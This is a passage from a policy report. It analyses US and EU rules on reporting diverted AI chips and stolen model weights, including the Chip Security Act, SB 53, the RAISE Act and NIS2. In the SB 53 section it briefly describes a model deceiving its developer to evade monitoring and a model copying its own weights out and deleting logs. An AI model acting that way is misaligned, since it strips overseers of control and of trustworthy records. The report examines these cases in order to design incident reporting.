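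Commerce could learn more from the reports by looking at which chips fail together. If someone unplugs 15 eight-chip servers, 120 chips at one site stop responding while the other 880 still respond. Random faults would almost never do that, and a power cut would probably affect the whole building. The rule could require an immediate report when several complete servers stop responding, and a monthly list of individual chips that have stopped. A smuggler who took one server a month would still be hard to spot, because its eight chips would be mixed in with about ten ordinary failures, but the list would show that all eight came from the same machine.

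### The 15 missing servers under each version

None of these texts would apply to the 125 servers that left the United States in October 2026, because no rule under them exists yet. Suppose the exporter ships the same order after the duty takes effect, and the auditor again finds 15 servers missing in Malaysia. The exporter would have needed a licence for the order, unless the recipient was a qualifying US-headquartered company.

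Under the May 2025 bill, an exporter with a licence would have to report promptly once the auditor told it that the servers were missing. It would not need to know where they were, because a server missing from the address in the application must be somewhere else. The forwarder and the auditor would not have to report. The reseller and the data centre would have to only if they held an authorisation of their own, such as a licence to rent computing power to Chinese customers. If the data centre had no authorisation and told nobody when it noticed the loss in November, nobody would have to report it until the December audit.

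If the recipient was US-headquartered and the exporter needed no licence, probably nobody would have to report the diversion. The exemption might count as an "authorization", but the exporter would have filed no licence application giving a location or user. It would already have sent BIS its monthly shipment report, which would show 125 servers bound for the intended destination.

The March 2026 text avoids this problem because it covers exported chips whether or not their export needed a licence. With a ping check, the 15 servers would stop responding on the day someone unplugged them, and a report would be due once the repair period had passed. With an audit, the December count would trigger the report. But Commerce would still have to specify whether Nvidia, the exporter, the reseller or the data centre should report.

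The newer trigger is also narrower because it covers only diversion to a destination of concern, which the U.S. House of Representatives' June draft defines as a country under a US arms embargo or any other country that Commerce adds. If the thieves plugged the 15 servers in at another warehouse in Malaysia, a location check could correctly show that the chips were not in China, and nobody would have to report them. The May 2025 bill would have required a report in that case, because the servers were not at the address in the application. If the servers stayed in place but the data centre secretly rented them to a barred company, the newer trigger would not apply. The older one might, because the chips had arguably gone to a different user.

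Under the June draft, Commerce might decide not to require any reports, which would leave the exporter with its existing duty to correct earlier statements. Commerce could also keep a register of each chip's location and current end user, and demand the necessary information from anyone involved in the chips' design, manufacture, sale, physical security, distribution or export. That could include the reseller and the data centre, whereas the May 2025 bill gave Commerce this power only over holders of an authorisation. A requirement to update the register within a day of any change would come close to a general duty to report a loss. The register is also optional, which Rehman criticises in the similar provision of the March text.

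The June draft also excludes chips still in the United States. In a scheme like the one alleged in the Florida case, smugglers buy chips before export and have no reason to install a security mechanism. A chip designer could put the mechanism in every chip it sells, but the draft does not direct Commerce to require that.

### Notices of large resales

The Center for a New American Security, the think tank that published Grunewald and Fist's working paper, proposed an alternative a month after Huizenga introduced his bill. BIS would receive a notice within a month whenever a transaction of more than 100 controlled items met the paper's conditions.

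For the 125-server order, the exporter would report its sale to the reseller, and the reseller would report its sale to the data centre. BIS would then have both companies on record, even if neither needed a licence. This is the main advantage over the May 2025 bill, which could miss the reseller. But the loss of the 15 servers would go unreported, because that number is well below the threshold and a thief would not file a notice. The reseller could also avoid the notice by splitting the order into one sale of 62 servers and another of 63, unless BIS added related sales together.

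How much the threshold matters depends on how many servers smugglers ship at a time. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for 2024 is about 140,000 smuggled chips, or 17,500 eight-chip servers. Moving them in lots of 300 servers, as in the Malaysian case, would have made about 58 shipments that year, all above the threshold, while lots of 15 would have made nearly 1,200, all below it.

The estimate doesn't show which is closer to the truth, because the evidence behind it is uneven. Journalists are more likely to hear about large schemes. An online listing may advertise chips that the seller doesn't have, or that someone else is also advertising. Notices of large resales would help narrow the estimate's wide range, because BIS could compare the chips companies report receiving with those inspectors find.

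### Paying whistleblowers

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would instead pay people to report. The Senate passed it in May 2026 and sent it to the House, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. It is not one of the three chip bills that Eastland described as cleared for the defence package.

A person who gave BIS original information leading to a successful enforcement action could receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected. Federal employees could not receive an award for information they reported as part of their jobs. BIS would have 120 days after enactment to set up a secure website for tips. It would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a report it found credible, and update the whistleblower every 30 days during the investigation. The bill would also provide for confidentiality and bar employers from dismissing or harassing staff who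 lawfully report.

This would reach people the Chip Security Act leaves out. A technician at the data centre or a clerk at the freight company may know who took the 15 servers, but neither has a duty to tell anyone. In terms of the volunteer's dilemma, the award can make reporting a gain instead of a loss for the person who does it. Because BIS pays only for original information, each person also has a reason to report before a colleague does.

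The bill's sponsors, Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner, argue that BIS needs such information to enforce its controls. Rounds's office cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions worth more than $100 million each. People inside networks of that size could expect a large award if BIS collected the fines that fund it. But a shell company in Malaysia may have closed its bank account before BIS finds it. The employment protections may be hard to enforce against a foreign employer, and a formal investigation that begins on the sixtieth day may come too late to find the servers.

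The Act could also make companies report sooner. A company can lose its credit for voluntary self-disclosure if someone tips off BIS. A manager who knows that any of 20 employees could earn an award for a tip therefore has less reason to spend months deciding whether to disclose.

### Supporters and opponents

FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, argued that BIS cannot keep up with smuggling on this scale without technology that requires and enables companies to report potential diversion. The argument is strong for the committee's text but weaker for the June draft, which might produce no reports. It also assumes that BIS will have enough staff to read the reports it receives.

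Senator Tom Cotton and Huizenga say that exporters would benefit too. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, published by Cotton's office, they conceded that no tool is foolproof but argued that better checks would let US companies sell "with greater peace of mind" and open new markets. They asked Lutnick to start requiring technical safeguards without waiting for Congress. But the benefit to exporters is less certain than the cost. The June draft only asks Commerce to recommend ways of relaxing export controls for chips with security mechanisms, so companies would have to pay for the mechanisms before they knew whether licensing would become easier.

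The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, recalled Nvidia's representatives telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

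Nvidia's later actions are better evidence, and they suggest that location checks are feasible for large, cooperative customers. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying which chips a customer has and where they are. The software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The association may still be right about the customers who matter most, because a smuggler can switch the software off or buy from a reseller that never installed it. Nvidia has also not shown how often legitimately held chips would fail the check.

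Other opponents worry more about sales. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the three chip bills with a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He fears that cost and uncertainty will likewise push chip buyers towards Chinese suppliers, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

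The comparison fits the bills that restrict sales better than it fits a duty to report. Under a duty to report, a buyer that keeps its chips where it said it would can still buy them, and it loses little when the seller reports a theft. But it may object to a foreign government knowing where its chips are, particularly if it runs them for a defence ministry or a bank. Huawei's figures also cover sales inside China, where the US government already restricts the most advanced American chips, so they are weak evidence of what a data centre in Malaysia would do.

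The June draft makes several concessions to these opponents. Commerce would not have to require a kill switch or any physical change to the hardware, and it could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness. To grant a waiver, Commerce would also have to find that the mechanisms were inconsistent with national security interests and that existing export powers had not dealt with competing foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and provide a quantitative analysis. Exporters therefore could not count on a waiver merely because a rival's chips came without tracking.

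## What developers must report when model weights are stolen or leaked

California and New York usually don't require frontier developers to report the theft of model weights unless it results in death or bodily injury. Both states require these developers to report serious incidents, but unauthorised access to weights counts as one only if it causes such harm. A federal export control on some model weights existed for 22 months, but BIS never enforced it and removed it in November 2026.

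### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), places the duty to report on frontier developers, defined as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Ten thousand H100s running at full speed on 8-bit numbers would take nearly two months to perform that many operations, and real clusters are slower. The total includes fine-tuning (further training on new data) and other major changes the developer makes later. A company that intends to pass the threshold has the duty from the start of training.

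The trigger is a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or modification or exfiltration (copying out) of them, that results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
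- Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception by a frontier model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

The developer must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

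The report can be very short. It gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to say how the thief got in, which host stored the files or how many other copies exist. It can choose whether to amend the report when it learns more.

These reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027, and it may pass individual reports to the federal government. BIS could therefore learn of a theft through the office, but SB 53 does not guarantee this.

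### The injury condition

A single injury, such as a broken wrist, can make a theft of weights reportable, but a $900 million loss to the developer may not. Financial losses of any size don't make a theft reportable under the first category. The second category covers property damage, but only above $1 billion, and only if the model itself did one of the listed things. If a stolen model carries out a cyberattack on its own and causes $2 billion of damage, the developer must report it even if nobody is hurt. If a rival company uses the stolen weights to launch a competing product, the developer probably doesn't have to report anything, however much business it loses.

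The 24-hour duty has the same limit, because it applies only to a critical safety incident. Suppose thieves announce that they will use a stolen model to attack a hospital tomorrow. Read literally, SB 53 doesn't require the developer to warn the police, because the theft hasn't yet injured anyone and so isn't a critical safety incident. A court might read the provision more broadly, since its purpose is to prevent deaths.

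The duty to report can also depend on who copied the weights, even if the lost files are identical. If a human intruder copies the weights and deletes the log entries, the developer doesn't have to report until someone is injured. If the model copies its own weights to an outside server and deletes the same entries, the developer may have to report at once, because the fourth category doesn't require an injury. The developer may also need time to work out whether a person or the model copied the weights.

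The legislature had a reason to limit the first category, since "unauthorized access" could include an engineer who opens the wrong folder, and a large developer might have many such cases a year. But the injury condition also excludes the thefts that officials would most want to hear about early. In its findings, the legislature wrote that timely reports should inform public authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks", and a theft that has already injured someone is well past that stage. A trigger based on the confirmed copying of complete weights would exclude cases like the engineer's and still give officials some warning.

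The condition also works only if somebody can connect an injury to the theft. A thief who runs the model on private machines leaves no record with the developer. If the model then helps someone make a poison, the police may find the poisoner without learning which model helped. In that case the developer doesn't know it has anything to report.

### New York's RAISE Act

The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's four categories almost word for word, including the injury condition, and uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

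The main difference is the deadline. The developer must report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours, a fifth of the time California allows. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or when it learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has.

A developer will nearly always have a reasonable belief before it reaches a final determination. It is safer to count from the earlier date, although the word "or" could be read to allow the later one. If the later date counted, a developer could delay its report for months by not finishing its investigation, and the reasonable-belief starting point would have no purpose. California's period runs from "discovering" the incident, which SB 53 doesn't define, so a developer there has more room to argue that it was still checking. Neither law specifies which employee's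 knowledge counts.

New York's law applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. The law normally wouldn't cover a developer that keeps an unreleased model entirely in California. But if a thief runs a stolen copy on a server in Manhattan, the model is arguably operating in New York. The developer might then have to report there, but only if one of the four categories applied.

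Like California, New York exempts reports of critical safety incidents from disclosure under its freedom of information rules. Its 24-hour duty and the required contents of a report also match California's. Both states can also accept a report made under a federal law, if the state office has designated that law as equivalent or stricter. In New York, the developer must still send the state office a copy at the same time as it reports to the federal authority.

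New York's law originally required developers to report a broader range of incidents. According to the National Law Review, the version first signed covered any incident that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and its examples included theft, unauthorised access and inadvertent release of weights. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the state's homeland security and emergency services agency. The legislature repealed that version before it took effect and replaced it with the current text.

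Some summaries mix the two versions. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a chart by Future of Privacy Forum analyst Gluck, attributes a "demonstrable evidence" requirement to the amended law, which doesn't contain one. A compliance team using the chart could wrongly conclude that evidence of increased risk is enough to make a theft reportable.

### The broader trigger in SB 1047

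California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to report incidents involving model weights even if no one was injured. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) lists "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of model weights. The developer would have had to notify the state's Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of the incident, or of learning facts that supported a reasonable belief that one had occurred.

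SB 1047 instead counted an incident only if it "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model that could help design such a weapon, the developer would have struggled to argue that the risk was unchanged. The increase in risk would have been less clear if the thief was a competitor that only wanted to save on training costs. The developer might also not know who the thief was, and the bill didn't specify who had to demonstrate the increase in risk.

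Even so, the bill would have required a report while there was still time to act on it. The developer could have assessed the danger on the first day, when it knew what the model could do, whether the thief had taken the complete weights and whether the safeguards were easy to remove. Under SB 53, the developer can't tell whether it must report the theft until it knows what happened to a victim.

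SB 1047 would also have required developers, before releasing a model, to take reasonable care to ensure that people could reliably attribute the model's actions, and any critical harm they caused, to that model. This requirement probably would not have worked against a thief who could alter the weights, but it would have given developers some reason to build in a way of recognising their own models' output.

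### Penalties and published promises

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the civil penalties for not reporting apply only to large developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to Gluck. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A start-up with $200 million in revenue and a model above the computing threshold must therefore report, but it faces no civil penalty under these provisions if it doesn't.

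For a company with billions in revenue, $1 million may be less than it expects to lose if customers hear of the theft, though the exemption from public records laws reduces that expected loss somewhat. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for any later one. If the computing power cost $100 million, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. But the Attorney General could have sought those amounts only for a violation that caused physical harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, and a late report might not have met any of those conditions.

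Large developers may also have a stricter duty to report under their own commitments. Both current laws require them to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer and respond to critical safety incidents. If a framework promises to tell the government within a day of any confirmed theft, a developer that fails to do so could face a penalty even if no one was hurt.

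The developer chooses the framework's wording, which is a weakness. It can promise to notify authorities "where appropriate", or remove a firm promise later, as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. Anyone judging whether a developer met its duties therefore needs the version that applied on the date of the theft.

Both states also prohibit a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. After a theft, a developer may usually stay silent about the stolen weights, but claiming that the model remains safely under its control could break this rule.

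The regular reports that large developers send to the two states are unlikely to reveal a theft. Every three months, or on another schedule, each developer must summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. A thief's use is not internal, so a developer whose weights were stolen could file a complete summary without mentioning the theft.

California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. A security engineer who thinks a theft has created such a danger could report it even if the employer has no duty to. Gluck notes that the RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

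### The export control on closed weights

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which created an export classification for model weights, ECCN 4E091. It covered the weights of closed-weight models, whose developers don't publish them, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations.

BIS also extended the control to some weights produced outside the United States through a foreign direct product rule, which applies US controls to foreign-made items that depend on US technology. *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, by the law firm Faegre Drinker, describes this extension. BIS also gave US cloud providers a new warning sign to look for, in which a US subsidiary of a foreign company has an advanced model trained and then asks the provider to transfer the weights to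 it.

The control had large exceptions. Companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries could send closed weights abroad without applying for a licence, except to countries under a US arms embargo. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the control also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open ones. A closed model could therefore have stopped being controlled when another company published the weights of a more powerful one.

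Companies were due to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, but the Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced the rule and repealed it in November 2026. The repeal removed the classification, as Morrison Foerster explains, and the foreign direct product rule for weights, according to Holland & Knight.

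Even if BIS had enforced the control, the control would have done little to make developers report thefts. A thief who sent controlled weights to China without a licence would have broken the EAR, but the developer would have had no general duty to tell BIS, as with diverted chips. The control would have mattered more after the theft, because General Prohibition Ten could have barred anyone who knew about the illegal export from storing or using the stolen copy. A cloud provider that found the copy on its machines might have had to ask BIS what to do with it.

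Without the classification, sending weights abroad no longer needs a licence on that ground, so the prohibition doesn't clearly apply to the stolen copy. BIS still addresses weights indirectly through its chip rules, for example in the confirmations it requires for H200 exports to China. In May 2025 it also warned that it could add a foreign company to the Entity List, its list of restricted parties, for training models on behalf of companies based in China or other embargoed countries if those models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. That warning covers training and doesn't require developers to report stolen models.

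### Weights copied from a rented cluster

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue has used 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model on a rented cluster in Virginia. It hasn't released the model, but its staff in New York use it. On Monday 1 March 2027, an intruder uses an engineer's stolen password to copy the complete weights to a server abroad. The developer finds the transfer in its access log at 9 a.m. on Wednesday. Nobody has been hurt, and there is no sign that anyone has run the copy.

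| Law | Must the developer report? | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No, because nobody has been hurt and no other category applies | Office of Emergency Services, if that changes | 15 days from discovering the critical safety incident |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | No, for the same reason | Department of Financial Services, if that changes | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief |
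| New York, RAISE Act as first signed (replaced before it took effect) | Probably, if there was demonstrable evidence of increased risk | The state's homeland security and emergency services agency | 9 a.m. on Saturday 6 March |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | Probably, if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm | Attorney General | 9 a.m. on Saturday 6 March |
| EAR with ECCN 4E091 (never enforced) | No general duty, but it could have sent a tip | BIS | No deadline |
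| EAR since 19 November 2026 | No general duty | BIS, if the developer chooses | No deadline |

The table leaves out Illinois's SB 315, the EU's AI Act and the draft federal FRONTIER Act. A developer that operates in Illinois or the EU needs to check the reporting rules there separately.

The host may have noticed the transfer on Monday, but neither state's reporting duty applies to it as a host. The developer can also tell the authorities voluntarily. Before it sends a written account to a state office, it should ask whether the account will stay confidential. The public records exemptions cover reports of critical safety incidents, but a theft that has injured nobody doesn't count as one. Another exemption might apply, but the developer shouldn't assume so. The states could encourage voluntary reports by extending the exemptions to them.

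### If someone is hurt seven weeks later

On Tuesday 20 April 2027, criminals use the stolen model to help break into a hospital's network. A ventilator fails and a patient is injured. At 10 a.m. on Thursday the police tell the developer that files on a seized computer match its model.

The theft has probably become a critical safety incident, even though it happened in March. In New York, the match is likely to support a reasonable belief, so the report would be due by 10 a.m. on Sunday 25 April. In California, the developer has until Friday 7 May if the call from the police counts as discovery. If the police add that the criminals are about to attack another hospital, both laws give the developer only until 10 a.m. on Friday 23 April to tell a suitable authority. The police already know about the attack, but they may not know what the model can do or whether the developer has seen other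 copies.

The developer could dispute whether the theft *resulted in* the injury, since the criminals might have broken in without the model or the ventilator might have failed for another reason. Neither law defines how close the connection has to be. Under New York's reasonable-belief standard, the developer shouldn't wait for an expert to settle the question. California allows more time, but 15 days may not be enough for a hospital to finish its own investigation. Both states allow amended reports, so it would be safer to report on time and describe the connection as unconfirmed.

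If the developer had reported the theft in March, officials would have had seven weeks to look for the copy or warn hospitals, though they might still have failed to prevent the attack. Under current laws, the first required report can come only after the injury has happened.

### If the developer licensed the weights to a customer

Suppose the developer had licensed the weights to a bank, and the intruder copied them from the bank's servers. The bank has never trained a frontier model, so it has no duty to report under either state law, even if someone is hurt. The developer must report, because both laws cover incidents pertaining to one of "its" frontier models, wherever the copy was stored. But the developer can discover the theft only if the bank tells it, and the bank could stay silent unless the contract requires disclosure.

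SB 1047 would have been less clear in this case. It covered incidents affecting the developer's model or any derivative that the developer *controlled*, and it treated an unmodified copy as a derivative. The bank's copy was on the bank's machines, so the developer could have argued that it didn't control that copy.

The frameworks are also less useful here. Large developers have to describe how they secure *unreleased* weights, and a model licensed to customers may no longer count as unreleased. A developer could therefore publish a detailed plan for protecting its next model and say nothing about the copies its customers hold. If the bank itself gives a copy to a subsidiary that the licence doesn't cover, the subsidiary's access is probably unauthorised, but the developer may see it as a contract dispute rather than a safety incident.

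### If another company fine-tuned the model

Fine-tuning makes it harder to say whose model it is. Suppose a medical software company licenses the same weights and fine-tunes them using 10^24 operations, and a thief then steals the fine-tuned weights. The company itself has used only 1 percent of the threshold. Both laws define a frontier developer by the computing power that the person "has used" or intends to use, so on the more natural reading the company isn't one.

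The fine-tuned model could still be a frontier model, because the laws count the computing power used in the original training run together with that used in later fine-tuning. One could therefore argue that the software company takes on the original developer's computing total when it takes on the weights. That reading would apply the laws to many small companies that have never run a large training job, which the California legislature said it wanted to avoid.

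If the software company has no duty to report, the original developer might. It trained most of what the thief took, but it may never have seen the fine-tuned version, and it is unclear whether that version still counts as one of "its" models. If it doesn't, nobody has to report the theft, even after an injury. The original developer would be safest treating the fine-tuned version as its own and reporting the theft, since it is the only company in the chain that clearly has the duty for the underlying model.

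SB 1047 set a clearer threshold. A company that spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations on fine-tuning would have become a developer with its own duty to report. The software company falls far below that threshold, and the original developer would have had to report only if it controlled the fine-tuned copy, so SB 1047 could also have left neither of them with a duty to report.

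### If the weights were public

Downloading weights that a developer has deliberately published for anyone to use is not unauthorised access, so the first category can't apply to ordinary copying, even if someone later uses the model to hurt people. The developer still has to report the other kinds of incident. For example, if the published model gives expert help with a biological weapon that kills 60 people, the developer may have to report harm from a catastrophic risk.

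An attacker can also tamper with a public model, for example by breaking into the official download page and replacing the weights with a version that gives dangerous medical advice. That is an unauthorised modification, and the developer probably has to report it if a patient is injured as a result. If someone instead makes a harmful version from a lawful download and publishes it under another name, the developer will usually have nothing to report, provided that its licence allows modification.

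An accidental leak, such as when an engineer makes a storage folder public by mistake, is closer to theft than to publication because the developer never authorised strangers to download the files. SB 1047 specifically listed "inadvertent release". Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, however, the developer would have to treat the downloads as unauthorised access and report them only if someone was hurt.

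If the developer officially publishes the model a month later and someone is then injured, it would be hard to tell whether the person responsible used a leaked copy or a lawful one. The developer would have to report an injury caused with a leaked copy but perhaps not one caused with a lawful copy, even though the files are the same. Download records from before the official release might settle the question, so the developer should keep them.

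## What hosts and downstream companies must report

A host may be the only company that sees someone copy a developer's model weights, but hardly any law requires it to tell the developer. In the EU, a host may have to report the theft to a cybersecurity authority within 24 hours but have no clear duty to tell the customer whose weights were stolen. Downstream companies, which use or build on a model they did not train, have even fewer duties unless the model itself causes harm. The United States and Britain have been preparing broader rules for hosts, but neither had brought them into force as of autumn 2026.

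### The three stages of an EU report

The NIS2 Directive, a 2022 EU cybersecurity law, covers cloud providers, data centres and companies in sectors such as energy. Each EU country applies it through its own law. Under Article 23, a company must report a significant incident to the national computer security incident response team or another authority (EUR-Lex, 2022). An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption of the company's services, financial loss for the company, or considerable harm to other people or companies.

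The company sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, stating whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it sends a fuller notification with a first assessment of the damage and any technical traces of the attack. Within a month of that notification, it submits a final report on the likely cause and its countermeasures. If the incident is still going on by then, it files a progress report and sends the final one within a month of dealing with the incident.

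For example, if a cloud provider becomes aware of an incident at 10 a.m. on Tuesday 2 March 2027, it must send the early warning by 10 a.m. on Wednesday and the notification by 10 a.m. on Friday. If it sends the notification on Friday, the final report is due on 5 April. These are maximum periods. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *NIS2 Notification Guide* (2025) tells companies to report as soon as they can and to wait until the deadline only in special circumstances.

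The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets more detailed rules for cloud providers and data centres. It treats a company as aware of a significant incident once an initial assessment has given it "a reasonable degree of certainty" that the incident has occurred. The company must make that assessment promptly, even if the first hint comes from a customer or a journalist. A developer that finds a theft in its own logs can therefore trigger the assessment by telling its host.

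A company that fails to report can face a fine. Each country must set the maximum fine for companies classed as "essential" at no less than €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For those classed as "important", the figures are €7 million and 1.4 percent. Reporting an incident does not in itself increase a company's liability.

### Theft of one customer's weights

An intruder could copy one developer's weights from a cloud provider's storage in Frankfurt without interrupting any of the provider's services. For cloud providers, the Commission's regulation replaces the general test of whether an incident is significant with a fixed list of criteria. The criterion most relevant to such a theft applies when a suspected malicious act compromises the confidentiality of data "related to the provision of a cloud computing service". It sets no minimum outage or number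 of users. A separate criterion covers compromises from any cause, but only if they affect more than 5 percent of the service's EU users or more than 1 million of them, whichever is smaller.

It is unclear whether a customer's weights are data "related to the provision" of the service. On a narrow reading, the phrase covers only what the provider needs to run the service, such as access keys and configuration files. Article 23 supports this reading because it refers to incidents with a significant impact on the provision of services, and here the services are unaffected. On a broad reading, storing customers' files is the service, so the files are related to it. The broad reading seems stronger because the 5 percent criterion uses the same phrase and measures the effect on users, who would normally care more about their own files than about the provider's.

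The provider has a better argument if the intruder used the developer's stolen password, because the provider's systems then worked as they should. But the criterion doesn't specify whose security must have failed.

Even on the narrow reading, the theft may qualify because of its cost. An incident is significant if it could cause the provider a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5 percent of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. The loss includes lost revenue and compensation to customers. If the developer rents 1,000 chips at €2 an hour each (€48,000 a day) and leaves because of the theft, the provider will have lost more than €500,000 within 11 days. A theft of weights could therefore easily meet this criterion if the customer is a large AI company, but might not if the customer is small.

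Another criterion covers the provider's own trade secrets, but not the developer's. An incident also qualifies if it could cause a death or considerable damage to someone's health. Unlike the injury condition in California and New York, this doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. The theft of a model that could help someone make a poison might qualify. However, a provider that has never seen the model can hardly judge whether it could do that, and the Commission says providers need not collect information they have no access to.

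The provider must also notice the theft. The Commission expects hosts to monitor their networks well enough to detect attacks by spotting unusual incoming and outgoing traffic. A transfer made with a valid password could still look like an ordinary backup until the developer tells the host that it wasn't one.

A provider that is unsure whether the theft qualifies would be safer sending the early warning, because the warning is short and wrongly staying silent could bring a fine.

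### Whether the host must tell the developer

Even if the host has to report the theft to the authority, it may not have to tell the developer. Article 23 requires companies to notify their customers, where appropriate, of significant incidents that are "likely to adversely affect the provision" of their services. An outage would meet this test, but a theft that leaves the developer's machines running normally probably would not, even though the developer has lost something far more valuable than a few hours of service.

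Separately, if a significant cyber threat could affect its customers, the host must tell them what they can do to protect themselves and, where appropriate, what the threat is. If the intruder still has a working password, the host should tell the developer to change it, and the developer would presumably ask why. If the host has already blocked the intruder, it could argue that no threat remains. The developer could reply that the stolen copy is itself a threat, but the developer may have no way to protect itself from that.

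The authority can fill part of this gap by ordering a host to inform customers about a threat. When disclosure is in the public interest, it can also inform the public or require the host to do so. But the authority may not know that the stolen files were model weights.

The form of the notice can also be a problem. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium lets companies inform their customers by any available means, including a website. A notice there that an intruder had gained access to "some customer storage" might not prompt any particular developer to check its weights. The EU could solve both problems by requiring the host to contact every customer whose data someone has copied, whether or not the service is still running.

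### Stolen servers and misused computing power

For a data centre, an incident is significant whenever someone compromises physical access to the site. If burglars take a single AI server from a data centre in Frankfurt, the operator must report it within 24 hours, even if no customer notices. The EAR contains no comparable general duty for a custodian of chips. But the report goes to a cybersecurity authority, and Article 23 does not direct that authority to inform BIS. It is less clear whether the criterion is met if an employee with a valid pass removes the server. The criterion does not cover a warehouse that stores servers before delivery, because a warehouse isn't a data centre.

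Misuse by a paying customer usually falls outside these rules. If a tenant uses rented chips to break into hospitals' networks, the host's own systems and data remain intact, so the host probably has no incident to report. A hospital covered by NIS2 would have to report the attack on its own network, but it might not know whose machines the attackers had used.

Article 30 lets the host report voluntarily. Companies outside the directive can also voluntarily report significant incidents, threats and near misses, so a developer could use this route. A voluntary report creates no new obligations for the sender, but authorities may deal with compulsory reports first.

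### Customers that hold a copy of the weights

The Commission's detailed criteria do not apply to most businesses that license a model. If NIS2 covers such a business, the business has to follow its country's general rules.

Suppose a Belgian electricity company runs a licensed model on its own servers, and an intruder copies the weights. Belgium's guide treats an incident as significant if it causes the exfiltration of trade secrets "from the entity concerned", which could include another company's secrets that the electricity company holds. The wording for cloud providers covers only the provider's own secrets. The guide also sets a lower financial threshold than the one for cloud providers, at €250,000 or 5 percent of turnover, whichever is lower.

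However, the duty applies only if the incident affects systems that support the electricity supply. The company may have to report the theft if it uses the model to predict demand on its network, but not if the weights were on an isolated research server. In either case, it would not clearly have to tell the developer, because the developer is its supplier and does not receive its services.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

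The EU's AI Act has a separate reporting chain for high-risk AI systems. These include systems used in employment, education and access to essential services, as well as those built into certain regulated products. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name, and a deployer is a company that uses it professionally.

The reporting duty applies to serious incidents, which are incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Copying a system's weights counts as a serious incident only if it leads to one of those harms.

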